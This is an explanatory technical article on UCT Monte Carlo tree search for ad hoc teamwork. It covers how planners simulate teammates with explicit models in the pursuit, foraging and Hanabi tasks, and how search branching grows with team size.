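# Monte Carlo tree search for ad hoc teamwork with explicit teammate models

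## Ad hoc teamwork and the UCT algorithm

Ad hoc teamwork means building an agent that can cooperate with partners it has never trained with and cannot control. The agent may be a robot or software, and its partners may be other machines or people. In one common approach, the agent simulates many possible continuations of the task before each move, using explicit models to simulate its teammates' actions. It then makes the move whose continuations scored best. The planner is often UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), a type of Monte Carlo tree search, which Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, say performs well when many agents are present.

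### What makes a team ad hoc

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, posed the problem as a challenge to AI researchers and illustrated it with a cycling accident. A cyclist falls in a park in a foreign country and is badly hurt, and several strangers run to help. They need to call an ambulance, check the victim's breathing and look for a doctor, but they don't know which of the others have phones or can give first aid, and they don't all speak the same language. A helper with first-aid training should examine the cyclist, unless another helper turns out to be a doctor, in which case the first-aider is more useful elsewhere.

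Mirsky and colleagues' definition of ad hoc teamwork rests on three assumptions, and the accident meets all of them. First, there is no prior coordination. The agent cannot settle roles or train with its teammates beforehand, although it may know something about them, for instance from an expert who has worked with them. Second, the agent does not control its teammates. It cannot change their policies, the rules by which they choose their actions, but it can influence what they do because those policies may respond to its actions. Third, the agent and its teammates share a goal. Teammates may also have private aims, such as a footballer's bonus for scoring, provided these do not conflict with the shared goal.

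*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the same three assumptions, so the definition has been stable. In practice, researchers interpret the shared goal more strictly than the definition requires. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the vast majority of existing work gives the agent and all its teammates one common reward. Terminology is less consistent, with some papers calling the one agent under the designer's control the "ad hoc agent" and others calling it the "learner" or "ego agent".

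In the neighbouring field of multi-agent reinforcement learning, a designer usually trains the whole team together by trial and error. Such teams often converge on arbitrary conventions that fail with a new partner. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for ad hoc teamwork research, gives this problem as the reason ad hoc agents must adapt on the fly. Zero-shot coordination is more closely related to ad hoc teamwork, and Mirsky and colleagues class it as the special case in which the teammates' behaviour comes from a reward that is always identical for every agent.

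It is hard to measure how well one agent cooperates because the easiest thing to observe is the whole team's performance. Stone and colleagues proposed a substitution test. The experimenter draws a task and a team that can do it competently, replaces a random member with the candidate, and records the team's score. A rival candidate then takes the same place in the same team on the same task. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate for that range of tasks and partners.

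### Two test tasks

Two small grid worlds recur in this research, and *RecBayes* (2025) still used both.

In pursuit, also called predator-prey, four predators try to surround a prey that moves at random. *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain* (Barrett, Stone and Kraus, 2011) uses a version in which the grid wraps round, so that an agent stepping off the right-hand edge reappears on the left. Because there is no wall to pin the prey against, all four predators have to block its four ways out. Each predator can move one cell left, right, up or down, or stay put. All agents choose at the same moment, and their choices together form a joint action. The moves then take effect one after another, in a random order that changes at each step, and an agent whose target cell is occupied stays where it is. Every agent can observe all positions, but none can send messages. The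 score is the number of steps to capture, so lower is better.

The ad hoc agent's best action depends on how the other three predators behave. One of the hand-written teammates in these experiments heads for the nearest free cell beside the prey and mostly ignores its partners. Another gives up a cell beside the prey to a partner that is farther away, which works well only if the others also yield.

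In level-based foraging, agents collect items scattered over a grid. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) gives every agent and every item a skill level between 0 and 1. A group of agents collects an item if they stand next to it, choose the "load" action in the same time step, and have levels that add up to at least the item's level. Two agents with levels 0.5 and 0.4 can therefore collect an item of level 0.8 that neither could collect alone. Each agent again has five actions, four moves and the load action. The team receives a reward of 1 for each collected item and no other reward.

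Albrecht and Stone chose the levels so that at least one item always needs more than one agent and the whole team together can collect any item. They ran the task on a 10×10 grid with two agents and five items, and on a 15×15 grid with three agents and ten items. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) came with a public implementation, including variants in which agents see only part of the grid or every agent must help load each item. Foraging remains a standard test. For example, *JaxAHT* includes it on 7×7 and 12×12 grids.

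### The Markov decision process

Planners usually represent a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Making Friends on the Fly*, model pursuit this way. A state is the list of all agents' positions, and an action is the ad hoc agent's own move. The teammates' moves are part of what makes the next state uncertain, so P accounts for them and they need no separate term.

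A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, the value Albrecht and Stone used, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.60 of an immediate one. Discounting makes earlier collection more valuable in foraging, where the reward for an item is otherwise the same whenever the team collects it.

The agent wants the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Let Q(s, a) stand for the best long-term reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The Bellman equation defines this value in terms of the values one step later:

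Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the maximum over all actions a′ available in s′. Once the agent has these values, it only has to take the action with the largest Q in each state.

Value iteration starts with arbitrary values for all state-action pairs and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The result is optimal, but the method has to visit every state many times, including states the agent will never reach. In pursuit, five agents on a 5×5 grid have 25⁵ possible arrangements, or nearly ten million, ignoring symmetries. Value iteration on this grid took Barrett and colleagues about 12 hours on a university computing cluster. They could not run it on a 20×20 grid, which has 400⁵ arrangements, or about ten trillion.

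### One rollout, step by step

*Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT, which estimates values only for states the agent might soon reach instead of computing the complete table. UCT needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state and a reward with the right frequencies, not explicit transition probabilities. It uses the simulator to run many rollouts, which are simulated runs from the current state to the end of the task or to a fixed horizon (a set number of time steps). It stores the results in a tree whose root is the current state.

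For example, a forager of level 0.5 might be four cells west of an item of level 0.8, with a teammate of level 0.4 already standing on the item's north side. A rollout begins with selection. Earlier rollouts have tried all five actions at the root, so a selection rule compares them and picks "east". The simulator returns a next state that is already in the tree with all its actions tried, so the rule picks again and selects "east" a second time.

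This time the simulator returns a state that is not yet in the tree, so the expansion step adds it as a new node. The tree has no statistics from this point on, so the simulation step completes the rollout with a default policy for the forager that is fast to compute, often a purely random one. Suppose the forager moves east again and then, on the fourth step, loads at the same moment as its teammate. The team earns a reward of 1, and nothing further happens before the horizon.

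The last step is backing up the return, the sum of discounted rewards. Each state-action pair along the path receives the return counted from its own position. The reward came three steps after the first "east", so that pair receives 0.95³, or about 0.857, while the second "east" receives 0.95², or about 0.903. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) writes the update as a running average:

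Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + [G − Q(s, a)] / N(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is UCT's current estimate of the value, G is the new return, and N(s, a) is the number of times rollouts have taken action a in state s, including the current one. If the first "east" averaged 0.600 over 79 rollouts, the eightieth raises the average to 0.603.

When time runs out, the agent must pick a real action. The original algorithm of Kocsis and Szepesvári picks the action with the highest average return. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) describes the same cycle for a planner with models of the other agents, but uses the most visited action instead. The agent then acts, observes what the others did and starts a new search from the new state. Albrecht and Stone kept the part of the old tree that was still relevant, which saves computation. They ran 300 rollouts per time step on their smaller grid and 500 on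 the larger one, with a horizon of 100 steps. A longer horizon would have changed little, because with their discount factor of 0.95, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than one hundredth of an immediate one.

### The selection rule

The "bandit" in the title of the 2006 paper is a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that may be better. Kocsis and Szepesvári treat every node of the tree as a separate problem of this kind, with actions for machines and returns for payouts. In state s, UCT selects the action a with the largest value of

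Q(s, a) + c · sqrt( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the average return so far, N(s) is the number of rollouts that have passed through the state, N(s, a) is the number of those that took action a, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. The second term is large for an action with few tries and shrinks as the action is tried more. It grows slowly while other actions are tried, so UCT never permanently stops trying any action. For an untried action, the term would require dividing by zero, so *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* samples untried actions first, at random.

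Suppose 100 rollouts have passed through the forager's current state, and consider only two actions. "East" has 80 tries and an average of 0.60, and "north" has 20 tries and an average of 0.50. With c = 0.5, "east" scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and "north" scores 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74, so the next rollout goes north despite the lower average. If the average for "north" stays at 0.50, four more tries are enough to put "east" ahead again. With c = 0.1, the scores would be about 0.62 for "east" and 0.55 for "north", so the next rollout would go east.

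The constant c has to match the size of the returns. In the bandit rule from which UCT derives, payouts lie between 0 and 1 and c is the square root of 2. With that choice, and payouts drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the chance that an action's true average lies above its bound falls as the inverse fourth power of the number of plays. Inside a tree, the return from "east" depends on later choices in the rollout, which improve as the search learns, so the averages drift. Most of the theory in the 2006 paper deals with this drift. For a finite horizon D and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, Kocsis and Szepesvári multiply the exploration term by D and prove that the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root goes to zero as the number of rollouts grows.

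UCT's guarantee applies only in the long run, which can take a very large number of rollouts to reach. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed cases in which UCT is too optimistic about poor branches. In these cases its regret, the total reward lost by not always taking the best action, can grow doubly exponentially with the tree's depth. Neither theorem gives much assurance about a planner with a few hundred rollouts per move, so whether UCT works in a given task has to be tested by experiment.

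Barrett and colleagues present their 2011 pursuit study as the first empirical study of ad hoc teamwork, which would make its planner the first UCT ad hoc agent to be tested. To speed up learning, they pooled the statistics for the same state at different depths of the tree, which the original algorithm keeps separate. They also used eligibility traces, which pass each step's correction back to earlier state-action pairs in the rollout, with a weight that falls off with distance. On the 5×5 grid, with three teammates that headed for the nearest free cell, a fourth predator that copied their behavior led to capture in 7.74 steps on average. An ad hoc agent using value iteration, which is optimal in that position, reduced this to 5.19 steps, and one using UCT reduced it to 5.50. Both planners had an exact model of the teammates' behavior in this comparison.

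## How a rollout simulates the teammates

UCT plans for a single agent, but in pursuit or foraging the next state depends on what every agent does. To account for its teammates' actions, the ad hoc agent uses a model of each teammate that takes a state and returns a probability for each action the teammate could take there. If these models stay fixed during planning, the task becomes an ordinary Markov decision process in which only the ad hoc agent makes choices.

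### From many agents to one

In a multi-agent Markov decision process, the next state follows from the joint action. Write a for the ad hoc agent's action and a₁, …, aₙ for the actions of its n teammates. The environment then has a transition probability T(s′ | s, a, a₁, …, aₙ). Czechowski and Oliehoek (2020), in *Decentralized MCTS via Learned Teammate Models*, fix the policies of all agents but one and fold them into the transitions and rewards. The states stay the same, but the only actions left are those of the remaining agent. If πⱼ(aⱼ | s) is the probability that teammate j takes action aⱼ in state s, the transition probability for the ad hoc agent alone is

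P(s′ | s, a) = Σ [ π₁(a₁ | s) · … · πₙ(aₙ | s) ] · T(s′ | s, a, a₁, …, aₙ)

The sum runs over every combination of the teammates' actions. The bracketed term is the probability of one combination, and T is the probability that this combination, together with a, leads to s′. Averaging the reward over the combinations with the same probabilities gives the expected reward.

Suppose a forager of level 0.5 stands beside an item of level 0.8, with teammates of levels 0.4 and 0.3 on two other sides. The forager can collect the item with help from either teammate, but the two teammates cannot collect it without the forager. According to the models, the first teammate loads with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.5. If the forager loads, both teammates join in with probability 0.35, only the first with probability 0.35, and only the second with probability 0.15. The team therefore collects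 the item with probability 0.85, so the forager can treat "load" as an action that yields a reward of 1 with that probability.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the teammates choose independently once the state is known. Two teammates who follow a shared secret signal would violate it, and the ad hoc agent would need a single model of the pair. The formula also assumes that the state contains everything the teammates respond to. If a teammate reacts to the ad hoc agent's previous move, Barrett and colleagues add that move to the state. Their 2016 article gives the same formula but omits the summation sign.

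In *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) let each model depend on the whole history of states and actions, so that it can represent a teammate who learns. Their planner weights the value of each joint action by the product of the model probabilities. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* uses the same weighting to estimate from recorded data how well a given policy would perform.

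### Sampling instead of summing

Value iteration requires computing P(s′ | s, a), which is a sum over the teammates' joint actions. With three teammates and five actions each, the sum has 125 terms for every state and every action of the ad hoc agent. UCT avoids computing this sum by sampling. At each simulated step, the simulator draws one action for each teammate from that teammate's model, then draws a next state from the environment. Each combination of teammate actions and next state is drawn with probability equal to its term in the sum, so s′ is drawn with probability P(s′ | s, a).

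In the foraging example, the simulator would draw "load" or another action for each teammate and check whether the combined levels are high enough. After 100 draws, the share of successes would typically be within about 0.04 of the true 0.85. This difference is sampling error, the part of an estimate's error that shrinks as rollouts are added, and it halves with four times as many draws.

Some planners simulate each teammate's most probable action instead of sampling one. Czechowski and Oliehoek do this with neural networks that predict the behaviour of cleaning robots. The approximation is good if the teammates are nearly deterministic. In the foraging example, however, the first teammate would load in every rollout, and the planner would treat its 85 per cent chance of loading as a certainty, no matter how many rollouts it ran.

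The simulator generates the teammates' actions, so the search chooses only the planning agent's own. A predator with three teammates therefore compares five moves at each node, whereas a planner choosing for the whole team would compare 5⁴, or 625, joint actions. The teammates' possible actions still increase the number of states that can follow each move.

The 2011 pursuit study offers a test of how much performance is lost by sampling. Barrett and colleagues gave value iteration and UCT exact models of teammates that act partly at random. Value iteration used the full probability distribution, while UCT sampled from it. On the 5×5 grid, with teammates that sometimes take a longer path to the prey, capture took an average of 7.63 steps with value iteration and 7.84 with UCT. With teammates that gradually tighten a circle around the prey, the averages were 5.82 and 6.07. These gaps of about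 3 and 4 per cent include the effects of every approximation in UCT, so sampling the teammates cannot have slowed capture much here.

### One simulated step in pursuit

In this example, the prey is in the centre of a 5×5 grid. One teammate is directly west of it, in the adjacent cell. Another is two cells north of the prey, the third is two cells east, and the ad hoc agent is two cells south. All three teammates are greedy, so each heads for the nearest free cell beside the prey.

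The selection rule picks the ad hoc agent's move, say north. The simulator then gives the three teammate models the current state, but not the ad hoc agent's choice, because all agents move simultaneously. The northern teammate's model returns "south" and the eastern teammate's returns "west". The western teammate's model returns "east" because that teammate is already beside the prey, and a greedy predator in that position tries to step onto the prey's cell so that it will follow if the prey moves.

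Greedy predators are deterministic in this position, so the simulator does not need to sample their moves. A stochastic model assigns probabilities to several moves. For one position, Barrett and colleagues list probabilities of 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002 for three of a predator's moves, and the fourth is zero to three decimal places. The simulator can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and choose the first move if the number is below 0.879, the second if it is between 0.879 and 0.998, and the third otherwise.

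Next, the simulator draws a move for the prey, say north, and a random order for the five agents to move in. If the northern teammate moves before the prey, it occupies the cell the prey was about to enter, so the prey stays where it is. The western teammate cannot move into the prey's cell, and the other two predators arrive from the south and east. All four exits are blocked, so the prey is caught. The 2016 article sets the reward at 1 for a capture and 0 for anything else, so the simulator returns the new positions and a reward of 1.

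If the prey's turn comes before the northern teammate's, the prey escapes north and the northern teammate has to stay where it is. The western teammate moves into the cell the prey has left if its turn comes after the prey's, and otherwise stays put because the prey is still in the way. In both cases the simulator returns the resulting positions with a reward of 0, and the rollout continues from there. The same joint action and prey move lead to capture in half of the possible turn orders and to escape in the other half.

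At the next simulated step, the models receive the new positions, including the ad hoc agent's, so the search can account for the agent's influence on its teammates. If the agent occupies a cell beside the prey, a greedy teammate that was heading there will turn to another free cell, and the rollout will show whether that helps. Barrett and colleagues measured how much the teammates' actions change with the ad hoc agent's move, on a scale meant to run from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. For their hand-written predators, the value was about 0.72 on the 5×5 grid and 0.80 on the 20×20 grid, so a planner that treated these teammates as obstacles moving on fixed paths would miss a large effect.

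### The 2011 pseudocode

In the pseudocode of Barrett and colleagues, the whole step takes up one line:

(s′, r) = simulateAction(s, a)

This function is the simulator and the only line that involves the teammates. To plan for different teammates, a programmer replaces the models inside it and leaves the search unchanged. According to a comment in the 2016 version, the function combines the known environment with sampled teammate behaviour. If the agent is unsure which behaviour its teammates follow, it can sample a model for each rollout.

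The code around this line shows how the eligibility traces work. Instead of waiting for the rollout to end, the program computes a correction after each simulated step:

δ = r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here a′ is the action the selection rule picks in s′. The correction δ is positive if the step turned out better than the current estimate for (s, a). For each state-action pair visited so far in the rollout, the program multiplies δ by the pair's trace e, divides by the number of visits to the pair, and adds the result to the pair's estimate. The trace is 1 for the newest pair, and the program multiplies it by a constant λ after every step.

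Suppose a rollout ends in capture on its third step, all estimates start at zero, and each pair is new. With λ = 0.8, the estimate for the third pair rises by 1, the second by 0.8 and the first by 0.64. With λ = 0, only the third pair's estimate would change, and later rollouts would have to update the earlier ones one step at a time.

The code also leaves out the depth index, so each state has one set of statistics for all depths. A rollout that reaches a previously visited state by a longer route can therefore use the statistics from earlier rollouts. This suits a task that runs until capture, because the best move from a given state does not depend on how long the chase has lasted. With a fixed horizon, sharing statistics across depths would mix estimates made with different amounts of time left. Barrett and colleagues note that similar changes had worked well in Go, but they report no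 comparison with unmodified UCT in the pursuit task.

### Why the model must be explicit

On a 20×20 grid, which has ten trillion possible arrangements, almost every state that a rollout reaches is new. The simulator still needs an action for each teammate in these states, which is why Mirsky and colleagues list explicit behavioural models as a requirement of planners based on Monte Carlo tree search. Other ways of storing experience with past teammates do not meet this requirement.

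One alternative is to store a policy for playing with each past team, as Barrett and colleagues do in PLASTIC-Policy, which they tested in simulated robot football. Each policy gives the ad hoc agent's own action in each state. The teammates' habits shaped the policy during training, but it contains no probabilities for their actions, so a planner cannot use it to predict how they would respond to a different move by the agent.

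Another option is to keep a record of past games, as PLASTIC-Policy does to recognise its current team. It finds the stored state closest to the present one and compares what happened next in that game with what has just happened. The comparison can rank past teams by their similarity to the current one, but Barrett and colleagues warn that two states the lookup treats as close can still lead to very different behaviour. A planner that used the record to simulate teammates would face this problem at every step of every rollout.

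An explicit model uses a rule to predict a teammate's actions, even in states that haven't been observed. A greedy predator's rule, for example, gives a move for any arrangement. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy consider the ability to plan in unseen states a central advantage of their method, as long as the models are reasonably accurate. They also propose a compromise for teammates that fit none of the prepared models, in which the designer specifies which features of a state the behaviour might depend on, and the program uses these to extend the observed actions to new states.

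Explicit models can also be combined. With four models of individual predators, the simulator can represent all 64 (4³) ways of filling three teammate positions. An agent that stores whole-team policies would need a separate policy for each combination.

### Tree search in Hanabi, with and without partner models

A partner model can add a lot to a tree search in the card game Hanabi. *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues, 2017) compared two planners that differed mainly in how they simulated the other players.

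In Hanabi, two to five players try to build five stacks of cards in numerical order, for a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and can use a limited supply of tokens to give each other hints about their cards. A hint scores nothing by itself, so its value depends on what teammates do with it.

Both planners had one second per move and began each rollout by filling in the hidden cards with a possible arrangement. The plain version used UCT's selection rule for the other players' turns as well as its own, so it spent rollouts on moves its partners would never make. The predictor version had a copy of each partner's program and queried it on that partner's turns.

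Each planner played a total of 11,200 games with seven kinds of partner, in groups of two to five players. The researchers ran the same tests with several rule-based agents, of which Piers did best, and with an agent that makes random legal moves. Some of the partners were designed to play badly, which kept all the averages low.

| Agent | All games | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
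|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tree search | 5.90 | 4.80 | 5.44 | 6.24 | 7.14 |
| Tree search with partner models | 10.74 | 8.36 | 12.14 | 11.43 | 11.02 |
| Piers (fixed rules) | 11.18 | 11.91 | 11.67 | 10.89 | 10.26 |
| Random legal moves | 4.59 | 1.68 | 4.30 | 5.83 | 6.53 |

Tree search without teammate models did little better than random play. Adding the models raised its average score by more than 80 per cent, and it then beat every other agent in games of three, four and five players. Walton-Rivers and colleagues attribute its weaker result with two players to the rollouts, in which the planner simulated its own later moves at random. Random moves tend to end a game early with a low score, and in a two-player game the planner makes half of all moves.

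The benefit was clearest with a deliberately flawed partner, which gives random hints and plays a card that has at least a 25 per cent chance of being right. This partner does better if others give it enough information. The planner with models averaged 4.82 points with this partner, compared with 3.26 for the next best agent and 1.80 for plain tree search.

These scores measure how much an almost perfect model helps. The predictor had its partners' actual programs and lacked only their random seeds. An ad hoc agent would rarely know so much about strangers. Even a perfect copy of a partner may be unusable if it needs information the planner lacks. Walton-Rivers and colleagues left out one strong type of partner because its program has to see the planner's own cards.

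### Searching over joint actions instead

*Online Planning for Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Wu, Zilberstein and Chen, 2011) presents OPAT, a planner that uses UCT without prepared teammate models. OPAT takes as input the number of teammates, the actions they can take, and a simulator that returns a next state and a reward for any joint action. After each real step, it observes every agent's action.

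At every step, OPAT estimates the long-term value of each joint action by running simulations that start with it. These values are the team's payoffs in a one-step game called the stage game. OPAT then simplifies the stage game into a virtual game, where the best joint actions have a payoff of 1 and all others have a payoff of 0.

OPAT chooses its own action with biased adaptive play, a method from game theory that predicts the teammates from their recent actions in the same state. It draws a sample of those actions. If the teammates appear from the sample to have settled on one of the best joint actions, OPAT plays its part in that joint action. Otherwise, it counts how often each combination of teammates' actions occurs in the sample and picks the action with the highest expected payoff in the virtual game.

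For example, two agents may want to meet, and meeting on the left is as good as meeting on the right. They have missed each other every time so far, and the teammate went left in seven of ten sampled plays. Going left then has an expected payoff of 0.7 and going right 0.3, so OPAT goes left.

Within the search tree, biased adaptive play again picks OPAT's action. An upper confidence rule then picks the teammates' actions by comparing the joint actions that include OPAT's choice. The simulated teammates therefore tend to do what looks best for the team. In the pursuit planner, they instead do what their models predict.

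OPAT has no past plays to sample in states that nobody has visited, so Wu and colleagues supply invented plays, chosen by an upper confidence rule that favours the best joint actions. This in effect treats teammates as sensible until their actions show otherwise. Wu and colleagues prove that OPAT converges to the best response with unlimited samples, but only if all the teammates follow an optimal policy for the team.

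The tests of OPAT used two-agent teams on three small tasks: pushing boxes, meeting on a 3×3 grid, and sharing a broadcast channel. Some teammates repeated patterns of random actions. Others chose actions using the optimal values but observed the state imperfectly. One comparison agent followed the best policy for a fully coordinated team, as if its teammate would do the same, and another acted at random. The scores are total rewards over 20 steps, averaged over 100 runs.

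| Task and teammate | OPAT | Optimal team policy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing, fixed patterns | 35.25 | −25.97 | −29.62 |
| Box pushing, imperfect sensing | 23.30 | −21.65 | −26.33 |
| Meeting, fixed patterns | 5.20 | 3.14 | 1.47 |
| Meeting, imperfect sensing | 6.30 | 4.65 | 1.98 |
| Broadcast, fixed patterns | 13.15 | 10.15 | 9.25 |
| Broadcast, imperfect sensing | 7.15 | 17.40 | 9.30 |

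OPAT won five of the six comparisons. The difference was largest in box pushing, where pushing the large box alone incurs a penalty. OPAT spent more time on a small box it could move alone when its teammate was erratic, and tended to help with the large box when its teammate was competent. OPAT took at most about an eighth of a second per step.

Wu and colleagues did not compare OPAT with a planner that had good models of the same teammates. In their 2016 article, Barrett and colleagues describe the three tasks as fairly simple and the range of teammates as limited. Larger teams would also be a problem for OPAT, because it stores a value for every joint action at each node. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and four have 625. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that problems with many agents would need more sophisticated ways of searching the joint actions.

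OPAT's one defeat came from a false assumption about its teammate. Only one agent can use the broadcast channel at a time, so OPAT often waited for its teammate to send. But faulty sensing sometimes kept the teammate from sending, and OPAT had no way to represent what its teammate could sense. The channel stayed idle 62 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the random agent and 10 per cent for the agent with the optimal team policy.

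## How the tree grows with the number of agents

Researchers often justify using UCT in ad hoc teamwork by analogy with the board game Go. In their 2011 pursuit study, Barrett and colleagues reasoned that UCT had worked well in games with a high branching factor (many branches at each node of the tree), so it should also handle the branching that several agents cause. They repeated the argument in 2016 and added that UCT could scale to large numbers of teammates in complex domains. The 2022 survey by Mirsky and colleagues gives this argument as the reason so many ad hoc planners use UCT.

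Shafipour Yourdshahi, Pinder and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in *Towards Large Scale Ad-hoc Teamwork*, arguing that each added teammate multiplies the number of possible next states, so the search tree grows exponentially with team size. They also note that earlier planners of this kind had not gone beyond four agents. Each side is partly right, because "branching" can mean two different things.

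### Decision branching and successor branching

Decision branching is the number of actions the search must choose among at a node. Successor branching is the number of next states that can follow one action.

In pursuit, teammate models reduce the number of options at each decision from 625 joint actions to the agent's own five moves, and it would still be five with ten teammates. Each of those moves can coincide with up to 125 combinations of moves by the three teammates, so the total is still 625 (5 × 125), but the search now treats the teammates' moves as chance events instead of choosing them.

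This makes a large difference when the planner can run few rollouts. Albrecht and Stone allowed 300 on their smaller foraging grid, which is enough for the ad hoc agent to try each of its five moves about 60 times, but too few for a planner that controls the whole team to try each joint action once.

Successor branching, by contrast, can grow exponentially with the number of teammates. Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues assume that each teammate might take any of its actions, and count the next states by multiplying the teammates' numbers of actions together. With five actions each, that gives 125 next states for three teammates and almost ten million for ten. If the teammates' actions are the only source of chance, this count is an upper limit, because different actions can have the same result. For example, a predator that bumps into an occupied cell ends up in the same place as one that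 stays put. Other sources of chance, such as the prey's random move in the pursuit domain, can increase the number.

### What sampling saves

The textbook chapter *Planning with MDPs* explains that UCT can handle exponentially many possible next states, which many other planners cannot, because it samples them instead of listing them all. With ten teammates, each simulated step of a rollout draws one action from each of the ten models, so the work per step grows in proportion to the number of teammates.

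The number of rollouts needed for an accurate estimate may not grow at all. Suppose the agent has a fixed plan, meaning a rule that settles its action in every state, and wants to know the plan's expected return. Each rollout gives an independent return between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the average of n returns is wrong by more than ε is at most

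2 · exp(−2nε²)

The bound gives n = 185 for an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the number of teammates. Ten erratic teammates may make the returns vary more than a single one would, but the bound allows for the greatest possible variation in returns between 0 and 1.

The number of rollouts needed does depend on how many choices the planner compares. To estimate five plans, one for each first move, all within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, the agent needs 265 rollouts per plan, or 1,325 in total. A planner for the whole team, with one plan for each of 625 joint actions, would need 507 rollouts per plan, or about 317,000 in total. The claim that UCT suits large teams is therefore correct for evaluating fixed plans, provided that models supply the teammates' actions.

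### What sampling does not save

The ad hoc agent starts without a fixed plan for its later moves, so UCT has to find good ones during the search by returning to the same node and comparing the results of different actions. These returns become rare when each action can lead to many successor states.

Suppose a forager with three teammates can choose a safe action that returns 0.5 or a risky one. After the risky action, one of its five next actions yields 1 and the other four yield 0. Which one yields 1 depends on what the teammates have just done. Ignoring discounting, the risky action has an expected return of 1 if the forager always responds correctly and 0.2 if it responds at random.

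UCT tries each of the five actions once in its first five visits to a node, and it can use the results to choose an action only from the sixth visit on. Suppose the teammates' 125 possible responses are equally likely and each leads to a different state. Even if all 300 rollouts began with the risky action, the nodes after it would average 2.4 visits each, and only four or five of them would get six or more. The estimate for the risky action would stay close to 0.2, so the search would choose the safe action and lose half of the available reward.

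More rollouts would remove this sampling error, but averaging six visits per node takes 750 rollouts with three such teammates, 3,750 with four, and about 59 million with ten.

Kocsis and Szepesvári recognised this limit when they introduced UCT. They wrote that if the search revisits few states, its performance falls to that of plain Monte Carlo planning, which samples actions without regard to earlier results. They expected UCT to do better when each action leads mostly to a few successor states. The pursuit planner pools statistics across depths, which helps a little, but the same arrangement of agents still has to recur.

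### Predictable teammates

How often the search returns to a node depends on both the number of teammates and how predictable they are. Suppose each teammate takes its most likely action with probability 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 evenly among four others. The probability that two rollouts draw the same action for one teammate is 0.9² + 4 × 0.025², or 0.8125. For n teammates who choose independently, the probability that all their actions match is 0.8125ⁿ. If each teammate instead chooses evenly among the five actions, the probability of a match for one teammate is 0.2.

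| Teammates | Possible joint responses | Chance of a match, 90% predictable | Chance of a match, even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81% | 20% |
| 3 | 125 | 54% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 35% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 12.5% | 0.00001% |

By this measure, ten predictable teammates cause about as much branching as eight equally likely responses, although almost ten million responses are possible.

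Predictable teammates let the planner handle a larger team on the same budget, but the search still fails if the team keeps growing. With three teammates who are each 90 per cent predictable, their most likely joint response occurs in 73 per cent of rollouts. Of 300 rollouts that start with the risky action, about 219 therefore reach the same node, which is plenty to learn the right next action there. If the forager responds correctly at that node and at random everywhere else, the risky action averages 0.78 and scores higher than the safe one. With ten such teammates, the most likely joint response occurs in only 35 per cent of rollouts. The risky action then averages 0.48 by the same calculation, and the search wrongly selects the safe action.

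Deterministic teammates add no successor branching, no matter how many there are. The two random types of predator in the 2011 study lie in between, and their predictability depends on the position. In one example from the paper, both types have only one possible move. In another, the most likely move of the type that sometimes takes a longer path has probability 0.879, while the type that gradually tightens a circle around the prey has two likely moves, with probabilities 0.596 and 0.388. If all three teammates were in positions like the second example, two rollouts would draw the same three teammate moves about 49 per cent of the time with the first type and 13 per cent with the second.

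### The comparison with Go

The first player on an empty standard Go board can choose among 361 points, so decision branching is very large. But each move has only one possible result, so successor branching is exactly one. A program that tries the same first move in 60 rollouts reaches the same position each time. Kocsis and Szepesvári accordingly list Go as a deterministic game, separately from games with chance or hidden information such as backgammon and poker.

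The opponent's replies add branches to the tree, but a Go program can choose among them during search, as it does with its own moves. Czechowski and Oliehoek point out that AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go programs, expand the opponent's moves in the search tree. The search can then explore mostly the strong replies.

UCT saves work in such games by neglecting poor moves. Kocsis and Szepesvári motivated the algorithm by noting that if the search can ignore half of the actions at each of D levels, the total work falls by a factor of 2^D, which is about a thousand for ten levels. The ad hoc agent can save work this way on its own moves, but not on its teammates' responses. If the teammates respond badly one time in ten, one rollout in ten has to include the bad response, or the estimate will be wrong. UCT's success in Go is therefore evidence about how it handles decision branching, which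 the teammate models have already reduced to five.

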